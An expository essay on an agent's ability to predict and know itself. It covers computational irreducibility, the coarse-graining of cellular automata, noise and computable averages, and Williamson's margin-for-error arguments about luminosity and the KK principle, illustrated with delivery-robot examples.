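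Wlodek Rabinowicz replied that the bet changes the options, since tea is worth $10 more to someone who holds the ticket. The price therefore reflects what Anna would do with the ticket, and she may still have a definite degree of belief about what she would do without it. James Joyce argued that beliefs about one's own choices differ from other predictions because the decision itself helps make them true. Anna can be confident that she will have tea because she is making up her mind to have it, whatever her past habits suggest. Her prediction then changes as she deliberates and doesn't interfere with it. Alan Hájek rejected the objection and held that it is rational to assign such probabilities while deliberating. If Anna could estimate yesterday how likely she was to have tea today, it would be odd for that probability to vanish when she starts deliberating and return once she has decided.

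Spohn's view fits Self-AIXI quite well. The formula for Q includes forecasts of the agent's later actions but not of its present one, so the probability of the present action does not directly affect how the options rank. That probability matters once the agent has acted, because ζ then updates on that action.

Embedded Bayesian agents do need to assign a positive probability to every action they evaluate. They evaluate an action by working out what they expect to observe given that they take it, which is undefined if the action has probability zero. Meulemans and colleagues therefore require a "grain of uncertainty," meaning that every possible history has a positive probability. An agent can meet this requirement by including among its hypotheses one universe in which everything happens at random. Any agent that meets it never reaches the certainty that Levi's argument assumes.

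But a very small probability can make the evaluation worthless. Suppose the robot takes the shortcut only in the random universe. When it considers taking the shortcut, it must conclude that it lives in that universe, so its estimate of what would happen at the charging point is unrelated to what would really happen there. Exploration helps here too, because a robot that sometimes takes the shortcut at random learns to give weight to realistic universes in which it does so.

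## The view that coarse descriptions escape computational irreducibility

A delivery robot that knows its own policy exactly may still have to run the policy to find out which way it will turn. If that takes a million steps and there is no shortcut, the robot can't finish the prediction before it turns. The physicists Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* (2004), argue that this matters less than it seems. People seldom need to predict every detail of a system, and there may be a shortcut for predicting its large-scale features even if there is none for the details.

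### Wolfram's claim

The idea of computational irreducibility comes from physicist Stephen Wolfram's *A New Kind of Science* (2002). In his version, predicting an irreducible system takes "almost as many steps of computation as the evolution of the system itself." He believes such systems are common, and on the Wolfram Science website he derives this from his Principle of Computational Equivalence, a conjecture that almost all processes that aren't obviously simple are computations of equal sophistication. He uses irreducibility to explain why human decisions can follow definite laws and still seem free. He suggests that the only way to work out such a decision is essentially to carry out the computation that produces it.

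Wolfram's main argument is about universal systems, which can carry out any computation from a suitable starting state. If a predictor could always compute a universal system's behavior faster than the system itself, it could do so even when the system was emulating that predictor. The predictor would then have to compute its own result faster than it does, which is impossible.

The argument has a gap, because emulation takes extra steps. Suppose the universal system needs ten steps to emulate one step of the predictor. A predictor 20 times as fast as the system finds the state at step 1,000 in 50 steps. The system emulates those 50 steps in 500, and the predictor can predict the result in 25. The predictor has then done 50 steps of its own work in 25, and repeating the process would keep halving the number, which is impossible. But a predictor that is only twice as fast needs 500 steps,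 its emulation takes 5,000, and predicting the emulation takes 2,500, so there is no contradiction. The argument therefore rules out large shortcuts that work in every case, as the time hierarchy theorem does more exactly, but leaves open small shortcuts and large ones that work only in some cases.

Researchers also disagree about what "irreducible" means. *Setting the Demons Loose* (Tabatabaei Ghomi, 2022) compares several definitions using bacteria that double in number every generation. Adding one for each new bacterium takes 1,023 additions to reach the tenth generation, while doubling the total takes only ten steps. Computing 2ⁿ directly is faster still, since ten squarings are enough for generation 1,024. On one definition, a process is irreducible if it has no formula like 2ⁿ. But doubling would be faster than counting even if there were no formula, so the lack of a formula doesn't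 rule out a shortcut. Zwirn and Delahaye's definition avoids this problem by comparing how fast different methods are.

Israeli and Goldenfeld treat irreducibility as equivalent to undecidability, which means that no algorithm can answer every question of a certain kind about the system's unlimited future. Undecidability is a different property from irreducibility. Even if no algorithm can always tell whether some pattern will ever appear, anyone can find the system's state at step 1,000 by running it for 1,000 steps. A proof of undecidability therefore does not establish how long it must take to predict the state at a particular step.

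### Rows of black and white cells

Most of the evidence comes from cellular automata. The simplest ones are endless rows of black (1) and white (0) cells that, like rule 110, update each cell according to its own color and those of its two neighbors. Three cells can have eight combinations of colors, so a rule is a list of eight results, and there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. These are the elementary rules. Rule 110 is this one:

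| Left neighbor, cell, right neighbor | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell's next color | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The bottom row, read as a binary number, is 110.

Wolfram sorted automata into four classes by their appearance. Class 1 automata settle into a steady state, and class 2 automata produce repeating or nested patterns. Class 3 automata produce patterns that look random, and class 4 automata produce localized structures that move and collide. He conjectured that most automata in classes 3 and 4 are irreducible.

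However, a rule whose behavior looks random can still be predicted without simulating every step. Tabatabaei Ghomi gives rule 90 as an example of class 3. Under this rule, a cell becomes black if exactly one of its two neighbors is black. After 1,024 steps, a cell is black if exactly one of the two cells 1,024 places to its left and right was black in the starting row. Looking up those two cells therefore replaces 1,024 steps of simulation.

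Rule 110 is in class 4. Matthew Cook proved that it is universal, so no algorithm can always tell whether a particular pattern will ever appear. Israeli and Goldenfeld knew of no other elementary rule with a proof of irreducibility, even in their sense.

### Blocks and coarse cells

Israeli and Goldenfeld divide the row into blocks of N cells and replace each block with a single coarse cell. A projection P determines the color of the coarse cell from the colors in the block. They then look for a coarse rule B that predicts the coarse cells without using the original ones. If A is the original rule, the condition is that

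P(Aᴺ(x)) = B(P(x))

for every starting row x. In words, running the original rule for N steps and then projecting must give the same result as projecting first and then running the coarse rule for one step. If this holds for one coarse step, it holds for any number of them. Anyone who wants only the coarse picture can then ignore the original row after the start.

Israeli and Goldenfeld (2005), in *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, work through rule 128, under which a cell is black at the next step only if it and both its neighbors are black now. A run of black cells therefore loses one cell at each end at every step. Let the blocks have two cells, and let a coarse cell be black only if both cells in its block are black. After two steps, a block is entirely black only if all six cells in that block and the two blocks beside it were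 black at the start. So a coarse cell becomes black exactly when it and both its coarse neighbors are black, which is rule 128 again. Here is a run of ten black cells:

| | Original cells | Coarse cells |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 00 11 11 11 11 11 00 | 0 1 1 1 1 1 0 |
| After two original steps or one coarse step | 00 00 11 11 11 00 00 | 0 0 1 1 1 0 0 |

Other projections fail, such as one that makes a coarse cell black if at least one cell in its block is black. The rows 11 11 11 and 10 10 10 both project to 1 1 1. After two steps, the middle block is 11 in the first row and 00 in the second, so no coarse rule can give the correct result for both.

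Israeli and Goldenfeld tried every projection onto two colors for blocks of up to four cells. There are 65,534 of these for blocks of four, excluding the two that give every coarse cell the same color. They also searched for coarse rules with more colors by merging as few block types as possible.

Israeli and Goldenfeld found coarse-grainings for 240 of the 256 elementary rules, including rules from all four classes. The other 16 were rules 30, 45, 106 and 154 and their variants, which swap left with right or black with white. They suspected that they lacked the computing power to find coarse-grainings for these. In *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata* (2020), Song and Grochow searched blocks of up to seven cells on a laptop, using a method that abandons a projection as soon as part of it fails. They found 56 new coarse-grainings between elementary rules, but none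 for these 16.

The most striking success among the elementary rules is rule 146, whose behavior looks random. Under this rule, a cell becomes black if it and both its neighbors are black, or if it is white and exactly one neighbor is black. If the blocks have three cells and a coarse cell is black only when its whole block is black, the coarse rule is the simple rule 128.

### What the 240 successes are worth

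Rule 110 also has a simple coarse-graining, even though it is universal. Israeli and Goldenfeld made a coarse cell black if its block is 01010 and white otherwise. That block can appear in the starting row but never later, because no combination of cells produces it under rule 110. The coarse rule is therefore rule 0, which turns every cell white after one step and keeps it white. This prediction is always correct, but it is useless for finding out what rule 110 is computing, and Israeli and Goldenfeld themselves call it trivial.

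The same trick works for most of the 256 rules. A rule is surjective if every possible row has a predecessor, so that any pattern can appear at any time. *A Note on Elementary Cellular Automata Classification* (2013) lists the surjective elementary rules, 30 in all, counting variants. Each of the other 226 rules has some block it can never produce, so with large enough blocks it reduces to rule 0, as rule 110 does.

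The 16 rules that resisted are all among the 30 surjective rules. The other 14 are easy to predict in full detail, because they only copy or invert a cell or, like rule 90, check whether the number of black cells in certain places is odd or even. The figure of 240 therefore isn't evidence that hard-to-predict systems usually have useful coarse descriptions. Any such evidence has to come from particular examples.

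Even the coarse-graining of rule 146 soon becomes uninformative if the starting row is random, because almost all the coarse cells turn white. One coarse cell in eight is black at the start, one in 512 after one coarse step, and one in 32,768 after two.

A better example is a universal automaton with 14 colors that Albert and Culik designed. Their design leaves some entries in the rule table open, and Israeli and Goldenfeld filled these in so that the cell keeps its color. The automaton then has a coarse-graining with four colors in which no coarse cell ever changes. The coarse picture shows the locations of three types of persistent structure but leaves out more complicated activity. So a universal system can have a coarse description that is both predictable and informative.

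Coarse descriptions can leave out two kinds of detail. The first is differences between blocks that don't affect what happens later. In rule 110, merging blocks that differ only in this way eliminates 1,131 of the 4,096 possible blocks of 12 cells. The rule then takes somewhat less computation to run, but it is still universal. The second kind is differences that spread through the original row without limit but never show up in the coarse cells. According to Israeli and Goldenfeld, a complex rule can have a simple coarse version only if the projection hides differences of this second kind.

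### Will I act?

An agent predicting itself can't always choose the easiest question to answer. Israeli and Goldenfeld describe an automaton in which each cell holds a letter and a digit. The letters follow rule 110, the digits follow rule 128, and neither affects the other. The digits alone give a predictable description of an irreducible system. But if the digits represented a robot's battery level and the letters its deliberation about where to go, the robot could forecast its battery level without being any closer to predicting where it will go.

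The answer to a question like "Will I act?" can depend on every detail, even though the question seems coarse because its answer is only one bit. Suppose the robot acts if the number of black cells in a region of 1,000 cells is odd. Changing any one cell reverses the decision, so knowing that about half the cells are black doesn't help predict it.

Coarse self-prediction works much better if coarse features control the action. A robot that always heads for the charger when its battery falls below 10 percent can predict this from a forecast of its battery level, without simulating anything else about itself. An engineer can design an agent this way, at least for the decisions that it most needs to predict. (Which summaries of a system keep the information that matters elsewhere is the subject of John Wentworth's work on abstraction.)

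The robot could also accept a coarse description that is right 95 percent of the time. Israeli and Goldenfeld required an exact match because approximate coarse-grainings of cellular automata are hard to find. Their results don't show how many rules have useful approximate descriptions, and even the 16 rules they could not coarse-grain might have some.

### How noise helps

Some long-run averages become easier to compute when a system is noisy. Suppose a robot that is working starts charging in the next hour with probability 0.1, and a robot that is charging goes back to work with probability 0.3. In the long run, it works 75 percent of the time, because at that share the switches in the two directions balance (0.75 × 0.1 = 0.25 × 0.3). We can calculate this without predicting what the robot will be doing at noon tomorrow.

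Braverman, Grigo and Rojas (2012), in *Noise vs computational intractability in dynamics*, ask when an algorithm can compute long-run averages like these. In the systems they study, the state is a point in a bounded region, and a fixed rule moves it at each step. Without noise, even the averages can be impossible to compute.

*How to lose at Monte Carlo* (2019) describes a simple system whose typical statistical behavior no algorithm can compute. This is possible because a position has infinitely many digits, which can serve as a computer's unlimited memory.

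Braverman and colleagues add noise, so that after each step the state lands at a random point within a distance ε of where the rule would put it. They prove that for almost every ε, however small, an algorithm can compute the long-run averages to any accuracy. Roughly, the noise erases the digits that held the memory. If positions run from 0 to 1 and the noise is about one thousandth, only about a thousand positions can be told apart, or about ten bits.

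The theorem requires a computable rule and a closed, bounded region with finitely many dimensions. The noise doesn't have to be uniform, but it must have a computable probability density. The time needed depends on further conditions:

- If the system has only one long-run distribution and its rule is quick to compute, the time is at most polynomial in 1/α, where α is the permitted error. If it grows as the square of 1/α, each extra decimal digit takes 100 times as long.
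- If the noise is also Gaussian (bell-shaped) and certain integrals are quick to compute, the time is polynomial in the number of digits. If it grows as the square of that number, twice as many digits take only four times as long.

Both bounds contain factors that depend on the system and on ε. *Tight space-noise tradeoffs in computing the ergodic measure* (2015) adds a memory bound for Gaussian noise on an interval. The memory needed grows only polynomially with the number of digits in ε and depends even less on the required accuracy.

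These results help an agent learn its habits, such as how much of its time it spends charging. They help less with its next action, which noise usually makes harder to predict. A forecast of 0.25 that the robot will be charging at noon tomorrow may be calibrated, but no one can tell from it whether the robot will be at the charger.

The theorem also doesn't cover rule 110 on an endless row or machines with unlimited storage, which can keep computing reliably despite noise. Real agents have limited storage, so undecidability isn't an obstacle for them even without noise. As *From “More Is Different” to Algorithmic Emergence* (2026) points out, a deterministic system with finitely many states must eventually repeat itself, so running it for long enough answers any question about its future. Time is still an obstacle, because a row of 300 cells has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ states and could take far longer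 to repeat than anyone can wait.

### Prediction by degrees

Some philosophers, including Mark Bedau, define emergent phenomena as those we can predict only by simulating them, and use computational irreducibility to explain why. Tabatabaei Ghomi objects that irreducibility, however we define it, rules out only predictions that cover every case, reach into the infinite future or are perfectly precise. For example, no single algorithm can decide whether a program halts for every program and input, but many algorithms could each handle a large group of cases.

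Definitions based on speed have a similar weakness, because they compare methods as the number of steps grows without limit. A method that takes 2ⁿ − 1 operations is eventually far slower than one that takes 100n, but it is faster up to n = 9. An agent that only needs to look a few steps ahead may therefore find a shortcut that the definition excludes.

Tabatabaei Ghomi also points out that predictions can be better or worse without being perfect. The Brier score measures this by summing the squared differences between the forecast probabilities and what happened, then averaging over all forecasts. For rain forecasts, 0 is the best score and 2 the worst. Suppose two forecasters are each right on six days out of ten. The one who is always 60 percent confident scores 0.48, and the one who is always 90 percent confident scores 0.66. Saying 50 percent every day would score 0.5. A robot with a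 mediocre self-model can therefore make useful forecasts if its confidence matches the model's accuracy.

This argument shows that irreducibility doesn't imply unpredictability, but it doesn't show that any particular irreducible process can be approximated well. Tabatabaei Ghomi says that irreducibility disappears in a coarse-grained view and gives the reduction of rule 110 to rule 0 as an example, but that is the trivial case, in which every coarse cell is white. Lower standards of precision also don't help much with a yes-or-no decision, because an agent can only lower its confidence, and a prediction at 50 percent confidence carries no information.

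*Mastering Uncertainty* (2025) goes further and attributes irreducibility to "our failure to identify the relevant variables." Its example is a gas, whose molecules move chaotically but whose pressure follows a simple law. That claim is too strong, because the gas law doesn't predict where any molecule will go, and its success doesn't show that every system has variables like pressure. *Governing the Rule Space* (2026) claims more cautiously that some aggregate quantities may be predictable even if the whole evolution is irreducible. It also notes that nobody has shown that legal or social systems are irreducible.

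Wolfram accepts that irreducible systems have predictable features. In rule 110, for example, shortcuts work for a limited number of steps wherever a few structures are far apart. In the Wolfram Institute's *Can AI Solve Science?* (2024), he writes that every irreducible system has infinitely many "pockets of computational reducibility." So he and his critics agree that some coarse predictions are possible, but they disagree about how often these include the ones that people or agents need.

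### Whether the interesting descriptions stay hard

*From "More Is Different" to Algorithmic Emergence* argues that for a vast class of rules, most interesting coarse-grainings "inevitably inherit the full power of universal computation," and treats Israeli and Goldenfeld's successes as exceptions. But it bases this claim on Wolfram's Principle of Computational Equivalence, which is a conjecture.

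Firmer support comes from physics, where a standard way to study materials is to repeatedly replace a detailed description with a coarser one and track how the description changes. *Uncomputably Complex Renormalisation Group Flows* (Watson, Onorati and Cubitt, 2021) constructs a quantum system for which each of these coarse-graining steps is efficiently computable but the whole path is not computable. Two systems can stay extremely close for an uncomputably large number of steps and then suddenly diverge. A large-scale property can therefore be undecidable even if each step is easy to compute. This result doesn't carry over directly to a robot with limited memory, because this kind of undecidability requires systems of unlimited size.

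The 2026 preprint also argues that coarse descriptions are hard to find. Most data have no short description. Fewer than one string in a thousand has a description more than ten bits shorter than itself. Even when a short description exists, no algorithm is guaranteed to find the shortest one, so agents have to discover useful descriptions by observation. But an agent only needs a good enough description of its behavior, not the shortest one, and a working robot's behavior is much more regular than a typical random string.

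A short description can also be slow to use. Wolfram notes that the pattern rule 30 produces from a simple starting row always has a short description, the rule and the row, but this doesn't let us find a distant cell quickly. The same point weakens Israeli and Goldenfeld's argument for their conjecture that almost every cellular automaton has a coarse-graining at a large enough scale. They reason that the rule for large blocks contains no more information than the original rule, so it must be simple in some sense. But rule 110 fits into eight bits and is universal, so the behavior of a rule that is simple in this sense can still be very hard to predict.

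*Computational Irreducibility as the Foundation of Agency* (2025) treats unpredictability as the basis of autonomous behavior. It calls a system irreducible if, for almost all starting states, predicting it t steps ahead takes time at least proportional to t. The paper tries to derive irreducibility from undecidability, arguing that a fast predictor could settle whether some property ever occurs. But a fast predictor only gives the state at a chosen step, and there would still be infinitely many steps to check. The proof also aims to establish irreducibility for at least one starting state, while the definition requires it for almost all of them. Even a valid proof would concern the system's complete state, so an observer, or the agent itself, might still predict coarser facts, such as which way the agent will turn.

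## The view that small errors limit knowledge of one's own states

A coarse description such as "battery low" helps a robot only if the robot can tell when it applies. Charge drains gradually, so the level just before the battery counts as low is almost the same as the level just after. In *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000), Timothy Williamson argued that nobody can always know which side of such a borderline they are on, even when the state is one of their own feelings and they are paying full attention to it.

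The argument starts from the fact that people can't reliably distinguish very similar situations, whether they are judging the heights of trees or their own sensations. It involves no contrarian machine or self-reference, so randomizing a prediction, which removes the contradiction in the contrarian's case, doesn't affect it.

### From safe beliefs to a margin for error

In Williamson's example, a person warms up slowly between dawn and noon. Luminosity and the margin for error together imply that this person still feels cold at noon, so one of the two must be rejected, and Williamson rejects luminosity.

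The margin premise is that anyone who knows they feel cold at one millisecond still feels cold at the next. Weatherson (2004), in *Luminous Margins*, gives Williamson's point that this premise can't be applied to its own result, because it starts from knowing that one feels cold but ends only with feeling cold. It therefore leads to absurdity only in combination with luminosity. This distinguishes it from the similar-looking premise that removing one grain from a heap of sand always leaves a heap, which can be applied to its own result until no sand is left.

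The argument for the margin relies on the idea that knowledge has to be safe, meaning that the person couldn't easily have been wrong. Srinivasan gives the example of someone who looks out of the window and correctly believes that it is raining, unaware that a prankster has covered the window with a screen showing rain. The person doesn't know that it is raining, because they would have believed it even if the rain had just stopped.

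Safety alone doesn't establish the margin, because the person might stop believing that they feel cold in the same millisecond that they stop feeling cold. Srinivasan fills this gap with the empirical assumption that people who believe something in one situation are disposed to believe it in any very similar situation. For example, anyone who thinks that a jar of 1,000 marbles contains a lot of marbles is disposed to think the same of a jar of 999. So in the first millisecond without the feeling, the person could easily have gone on believing that they felt cold, even if they actually stopped. Their belief one millisecond earlier was therefore true only by luck.

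Approximate descriptions such as "roughly cold" and "at least 70 percent likely to be cold" also have borderlines, so using them only moves the point where knowledge fails. But the argument doesn't rule out knowledge for most of the morning. At dawn, the person is far from the borderline and knows that they feel cold.

### The price of knowing that one knows

The margin also affects what agents can know about their own knowledge. Suppose a delivery robot's motor counts as warm at 20 degrees or above, and the robot needs a margin of 2 degrees. The robot knows that the motor is warm only if every temperature within 2 degrees of the actual one also counts as warm, so the motor must be at 22 degrees or above.

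Knowing that the motor is warm then has its own borderline, at 22 degrees. By the same reasoning, the robot knows that it knows only at 24 degrees or above. Each further level requires another 2 degrees, so the nth level starts at 20 + 2n. At 31 degrees the robot has five levels of knowledge but not the sixth, which starts at 32.

The KK principle is that anyone who knows something is in a position to know that they know it. At 23 degrees the robot is a counterexample. This can matter in practice if the robot is instructed to report a warm motor only when it knows that the motor is warm. At 23 degrees it is allowed to make the report but doesn't know that it is. If it waits until it knows that it is allowed, it won't report until 24 degrees, and so will follow a stricter rule than the one its designers wrote.

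A better sensor shrinks the margin that each level requires. With a margin of 0.1 degrees, the robot would have 110 levels at 31 degrees. The number of levels is finite for any margin above zero, but few tasks need more than two or three.

### Feelings that are also beliefs

Many critics reject the margin for error and keep luminosity. Weatherson accepts that knowledge has to be safe but disagrees about what safety requires. Suppose Mr. Davis guesses that 193 + 245 = 438. The sum would be the same in any similar situation, but he doesn't know it, because he could easily have guessed 338. Safety must therefore depend on whether the belief could easily have been false rather than on whether the fact could have been different.

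Now suppose that the brain state that makes Mr. Davis feel cold is also his belief that he feels cold. The belief ends when the feeling does, so he never holds it falsely. He then knows that he feels cold up to the last millisecond of the feeling. Berker (2008), in *Luminosity Regained*, generalizes the objection. Williamson's argument works only if a person's beliefs about a condition can diverge radically from whether it holds, even after ideal reflection, and Berker thinks that no defender of luminosity should grant this.

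Srinivasan replies that even if belief and feeling always ended together, confidence would still fade gradually. Henrietta, for example, watches a full glass drain and judges whether it is at least half empty. She believes this once she is 80 percent confident, which happens exactly when the glass is half empty. An instant earlier, she was 79 percent confident that it was at least half empty, and it was not. Srinivasan argues that Henrietta was too close to error to know at the halfway point that the glass was half empty, because people sometimes act on things they are 79 percent confident of.

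Berker objects that this standard demands perfect reliability and so leads to skepticism. But the standard still allows knowledge in clear cases. For example, Henrietta knows that the glass is at least half empty when it is nearly drained.

The reply is more convincing for people than for machines. We could program a robot to act on claims it is at least 80 percent confident of and ignore the rest. Being 79 percent confident of something false would then never lead it to do anything wrong. Srinivasan accepts that a creature could be luminous if its confidence jumped at the borderline, for example from 0 to 80 percent, and thinks the important question is whether human beings are like that.

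In *Disjunctive Luminosity*, Johnson defends luminosity by looking at what a belief is based on. When people in pain believe they are in pain, the pain itself is the basis of the belief. A false belief that one is in pain must have some other basis, so it doesn't make the true belief unsafe, however similar the two cases seem. Johnson accepts that such false beliefs occur, as when a patient in a dentist's chair mistakes dread of the approaching drill for pain.

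This may settle which beliefs count as knowledge. It is less helpful for deciding how far to trust an agent's reports about itself, because the false reports are just as frequent whatever their basis.

Even if these defenses succeed, they cover very little of a self-model. Weatherson concedes that few states could also be beliefs about themselves. Feeling cold might be one, but knowing where to buy the best Guinness isn't, so a person can know where to buy it without knowing that they know. Weatherson therefore accepts Williamson's case against KK. The facts a robot needs for planning, such as what it knows and how it tends to behave, are more like knowing where to buy Guinness than like feeling cold.

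### Access that is ideal, and access that is imprecise

Other philosophers accept Williamson's argument and ask how much self-knowledge it leaves. In *Mentalism and Epistemic Transparency*, Smithies distinguishes having good enough evidence from being able to use it. Suppose someone sees the shade red-48 but couldn't tell it from red-47 or red-49 if the shades appeared one after another. According to Smithies, the experience justifies the belief that the shade is red-48, but the person can't form that belief reliably. Similarly, a person's evidence about whether they feel cold might change abruptly at the borderline even though their beliefs can't change with it. In that case, Williamson has found a limit on human judgment, but an ideal judge with the same evidence would always know whether the person feels cold.

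That may be enough for a theory of evidence, but it doesn't help an agent with limited powers of discrimination, whose self-model can contain only what it can use. Smithies also argues that replacing knowledge with justified belief doesn't help such an agent. Suppose people were always in a position to have a justified and correct belief about whether they felt cold. When they felt cold, the feeling itself would be their evidence. A belief they could easily have held without the feeling wouldn't be properly based on that evidence, so justified belief would need a margin too.

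In *Privileged access without luminosity*, Merlo points out that Williamson's argument doesn't show that anyone is ever wrong about their own feelings. People near the borderline can suspend judgment, and they usually know something else that answers the question just as well. For example, someone who can't tell whether they still feel cold may know that they feel barely cold, which is a good answer to "How cold do you feel?"

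Merlo compares this with owning an accurate but imperfect weather station. If the wind is blowing at 12.43 miles per hour, the owner may know only that its speed is between 12.3 and 12.5. The owner never learns some exact facts about the weather, but no aspect of it is hidden. Merlo calls the corresponding view of the mind a "cognitive halo." On this view, people always have adequate knowledge of each aspect of their mental life, but which descriptions they can apply changes from moment to moment. He argues only that Williamson's argument allows such a halo, not that people have one.

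Suppose a robot's motor is between 12 and 28 degrees, and the robot sorts temperatures into the ranges 10–20 and 20–30. With a margin of 2 degrees, it doesn't know which range applies when the motor is at 19 or 21. If we add a third range, 15–25, every temperature from 12 to 28 is at least 2 degrees inside one of the three. The robot can then pick the range whose midpoint is nearest to its sensor reading, and that range is correct as long as the reading is off by no more than 2 degrees. A tiny error may change which of two overlapping ranges the robot picks, but both are correct where they overlap.

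The robot can't tell from the overlapping ranges whether the motor has passed 20 degrees. If a rule makes something important depend on exactly that point, the robot again faces borderline cases. The limit therefore depends partly on which questions an agent's designers make it answer.

### Knowing what one probably doesn't know

An agent can also answer the question about 20 degrees with a probability. Suppose the sensor's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 degree, and the robot has no other information about the temperature. The probability that the motor has reached 20 degrees is then 50 percent for a reading of 20, 84 percent for a reading of 21, and 98 percent for a reading of 22. In the band where the robot didn't know the answer, it now has a middling probability, and it can weigh the harm of a mistake against the harm of waiting.

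Probabilities give stranger results when applied to what the agent knows. In *Very Improbable Knowing*, Williamson (2013) describes someone looking from a distance at a round dial with one hand and many unmarked positions. Suppose the dial has 1,000 positions and the observer can locate the hand to within 10 of them. If the hand is at position 500, the most the observer can know is that it is from 490 to 510.

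If the hand had been at 501, the observer couldn't have ruled out 511, and so wouldn't have known that the hand was between 490 and 510. The same reasoning applies to every position other than 500, so the observer knows this only if the hand is at exactly 500, one of 21 positions that are equally likely on their evidence. The observer therefore knows that the hand is between 490 and 510, but on their own evidence there is only about a 5 percent chance that they know it.

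For a margin of h positions, the probability is 1/(2h + 1). If the designer gives the dial ten times as many positions and the observer's eyesight stays the same, h rises from 10 to 100 and the probability falls to about 0.5 percent. Williamson uses the same model to argue that believing something can be rational even when one's evidence makes it almost certain that the belief isn't rational.

The observer in this example also knows exactly how good their eyesight is, which is unrealistic. Williamson therefore considers an observer who is unsure of their margin and thinks it equally likely to be smaller or larger than it is. He shows that, for the strongest claim this observer knows about the hand, the probability that they know it is still at most 1/2.

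But the result depends on asking about the strongest claim. In the original example, the observer can be much more confident of knowing something slightly weaker:

| Claim about the hand | Positions, out of 21, at which the observer would know it | Probability that the observer knows it |
|---|---|---|
| From 490 to 510 | 1 | 5% |
| From 488 to 512 | 5 | 24% |
| From 485 to 515 | 11 | 52% |
| From 480 to 520 | 21 | 100% |

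The observer can be certain of knowing the claim if it is widened by one more margin on each side. The robot needed the same widening, in degrees, to reach its second level of knowledge. Improbable knowing is therefore a problem mainly for agents that state what they know as precisely as they can and then ask whether they know it.

It also does no harm to an agent that needs to know only where the hand is. Given what the observer knows, the probability that the hand is between 490 and 510 is 1, and the observer can act on that without asking whether they know it. Problems arise for rules that refer to the agent's own knowledge, such as the robot's rule for reporting a warm motor.

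Describing self-knowledge with probabilities still leaves some borderline cases, because probabilities can also vary gradually. An agent may be unable to tell whether its confidence is just above or just below 90 percent. Logical inductors have a similar margin of uncertainty when they assign probabilities to claims about their own probabilities.

### Defending iterated knowledge

Defenders of KK usually deny that what people know shifts with every tiny change in the world. Williamson's *The KK Principle and Rotational Symmetry* discusses a version of this view that he attributes to Daniel Greco and Robert Stalnaker. On this account, an internal state carries information about the outside world as long as conditions are normal. Suppose a robot's sensor reads 21 degrees, and under normal conditions the sensor is never off by more than 2 degrees. The robot then knows that the temperature is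 between 19 and 23. It would know the same thing in every other normal situation with that reading, so it also knows that it knows.

In *Knowledge from Probability*, Goodman and Salow (2021) also base knowledge on normality. They compare situations by how normal they are, define normality in terms of probability, and apply the theory to quantities that people measure inexactly.

Williamson objects that what is normal can change. Soon after women won the vote, it was normal for women to vote, but it wasn't yet normal for this to be normal. So an argument that conditions are normal doesn't show that they are normally normal, which the second level of knowledge would require.

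His other objection uses the symmetry of the unmarked dial. Suppose the hand's position determines the observer's internal state, and no position is special. If two neighboring positions produced the same state, every pair of neighboring positions would. All positions would then produce the same state, and the observer would learn nothing by looking. So every position must produce a different state. If people always know which internal state they are in, the observer can work out exactly where the hand is, which nobody with ordinary eyesight can do.

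Williamson concludes that being in a state isn't enough for knowing which state it is. A person's body carries exact information about their blood pressure, but they still have to measure it. Even if an observer's brain contained a perfect image of the gauge's dial, the observer would still have to read it.

This is a strong objection to the view that people automatically know their internal states. It is weaker against a robot with a digital sensor. A sensor that rounds to whole degrees gives the same reading for 20.6 and 21.4 but different readings for 21.4 and 21.6, even though the second pair is closer together. The symmetry argument therefore doesn't apply, and the robot's program can work directly with the number 21.

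Another argument against KK doesn't depend on eyesight. In *Taking a chance on KK*, Goodman and Salow (2017) consider someone who flips 1,000 fair coins in order and stops at the first heads. An onlooker who knows the plan surely knows in advance that the last coin will stay unflipped. So there must be a first coin, say the 21st, that the onlooker knows will stay unflipped. The onlooker knows that the 20th coin won't land tails, because if it did, the 21st would be flipped next. Yet the 20th coin is fair, and for all the onlooker knows, it will be flipped.

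We might reply that the onlooker has this knowledge only because the flipper will in fact stop before the 20th coin. But if KK is true, an onlooker who accepts this reply can know that they have this knowledge and infer that the flipper won't reach the 20th coin, which by assumption they don't know.

Goodman and Salow show that a defender of KK can give a consistent account of the coins, but the account implies that people can know something that has a substantial chance of being false, as long as they don't know that it has that chance. This takes away much of KK's appeal as common sense, though it doesn't refute the principle.

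### When the state is a 0 or a 1

Apart from the digital reading, the states discussed so far all change gradually. But a register in a computer's memory holds either a 0 or a 1, with no gradual transition between them.

According to Merlo, Williamson's argument requires that the agent can leave the condition while attending to whether it is in it, and that its confidence can fade gradually as it does so. The second requirement fails for a program that reads a register correctly. When the content changes from 1 to 0, the program goes from being fully confident that it is 1 to being fully confident that it is 0. Srinivasan allows that this kind of jump would make a condition luminous.

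Mahtani (2008) reaches a related conclusion in *Williamson on inexact knowledge*. The argument for a margin fails if the quantity has the same value in every situation close to the actual one. Suppose error correction holds a register at 1 so firmly that the register couldn't easily have held a 0. A belief that it holds a 1 then couldn't easily have been false, so no margin is necessary. If the program would also read the register correctly in every close situation, it can know that it knows without needing a clearer case.

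The physical register is less tidy, because a 1 is stored as a voltage. One common type of circuit treats any input below 0.8 volts as a 0 and any input above 2 volts as a 1. Engineers build in the gap as a margin for error. They make the voltage cross it quickly and time the rest of the circuit so that no other part reads the voltage during the crossing. Borderline voltages still occur, but the machine rarely has to read one. When these precautions fail, the result can resemble a digital scale whose display flickers between 832 and 833 grams, an example from Weatherson's *Margins and Errors*.

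Being able to read a register without error also doesn't make the measurement stored in it more accurate. A robot may know for certain that its "battery low" flag is on without knowing whether the charge is below 10 percent. With discrete states, an agent knows its own records and stored decisions exactly, but its knowledge of its temperature or charge is only as accurate as its sensors.

Noise in the reading process causes a different problem. Suppose a program misreads a register at random 10 percent of the time. Knowledge of a gradual state fails only near the borderline, but here there is no borderline, and any reading could be wrong. If knowledge has to be safe from error, a single reading never provides it.

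Repetition can make such errors very rare. If the program takes several independent readings of an unchanging register and goes with the majority, it is wrong 2.8 percent of the time with three readings, about 0.03 percent with 11, and about once in 740,000 tries with 21. Repetition helps much less with a continuous quantity such as temperature. Averaging 100 readings typically cuts the error from 1 degree to 0.1, but the program still can't reliably tell which side of 20 degrees a motor is on if its temperature is close enough to 20.

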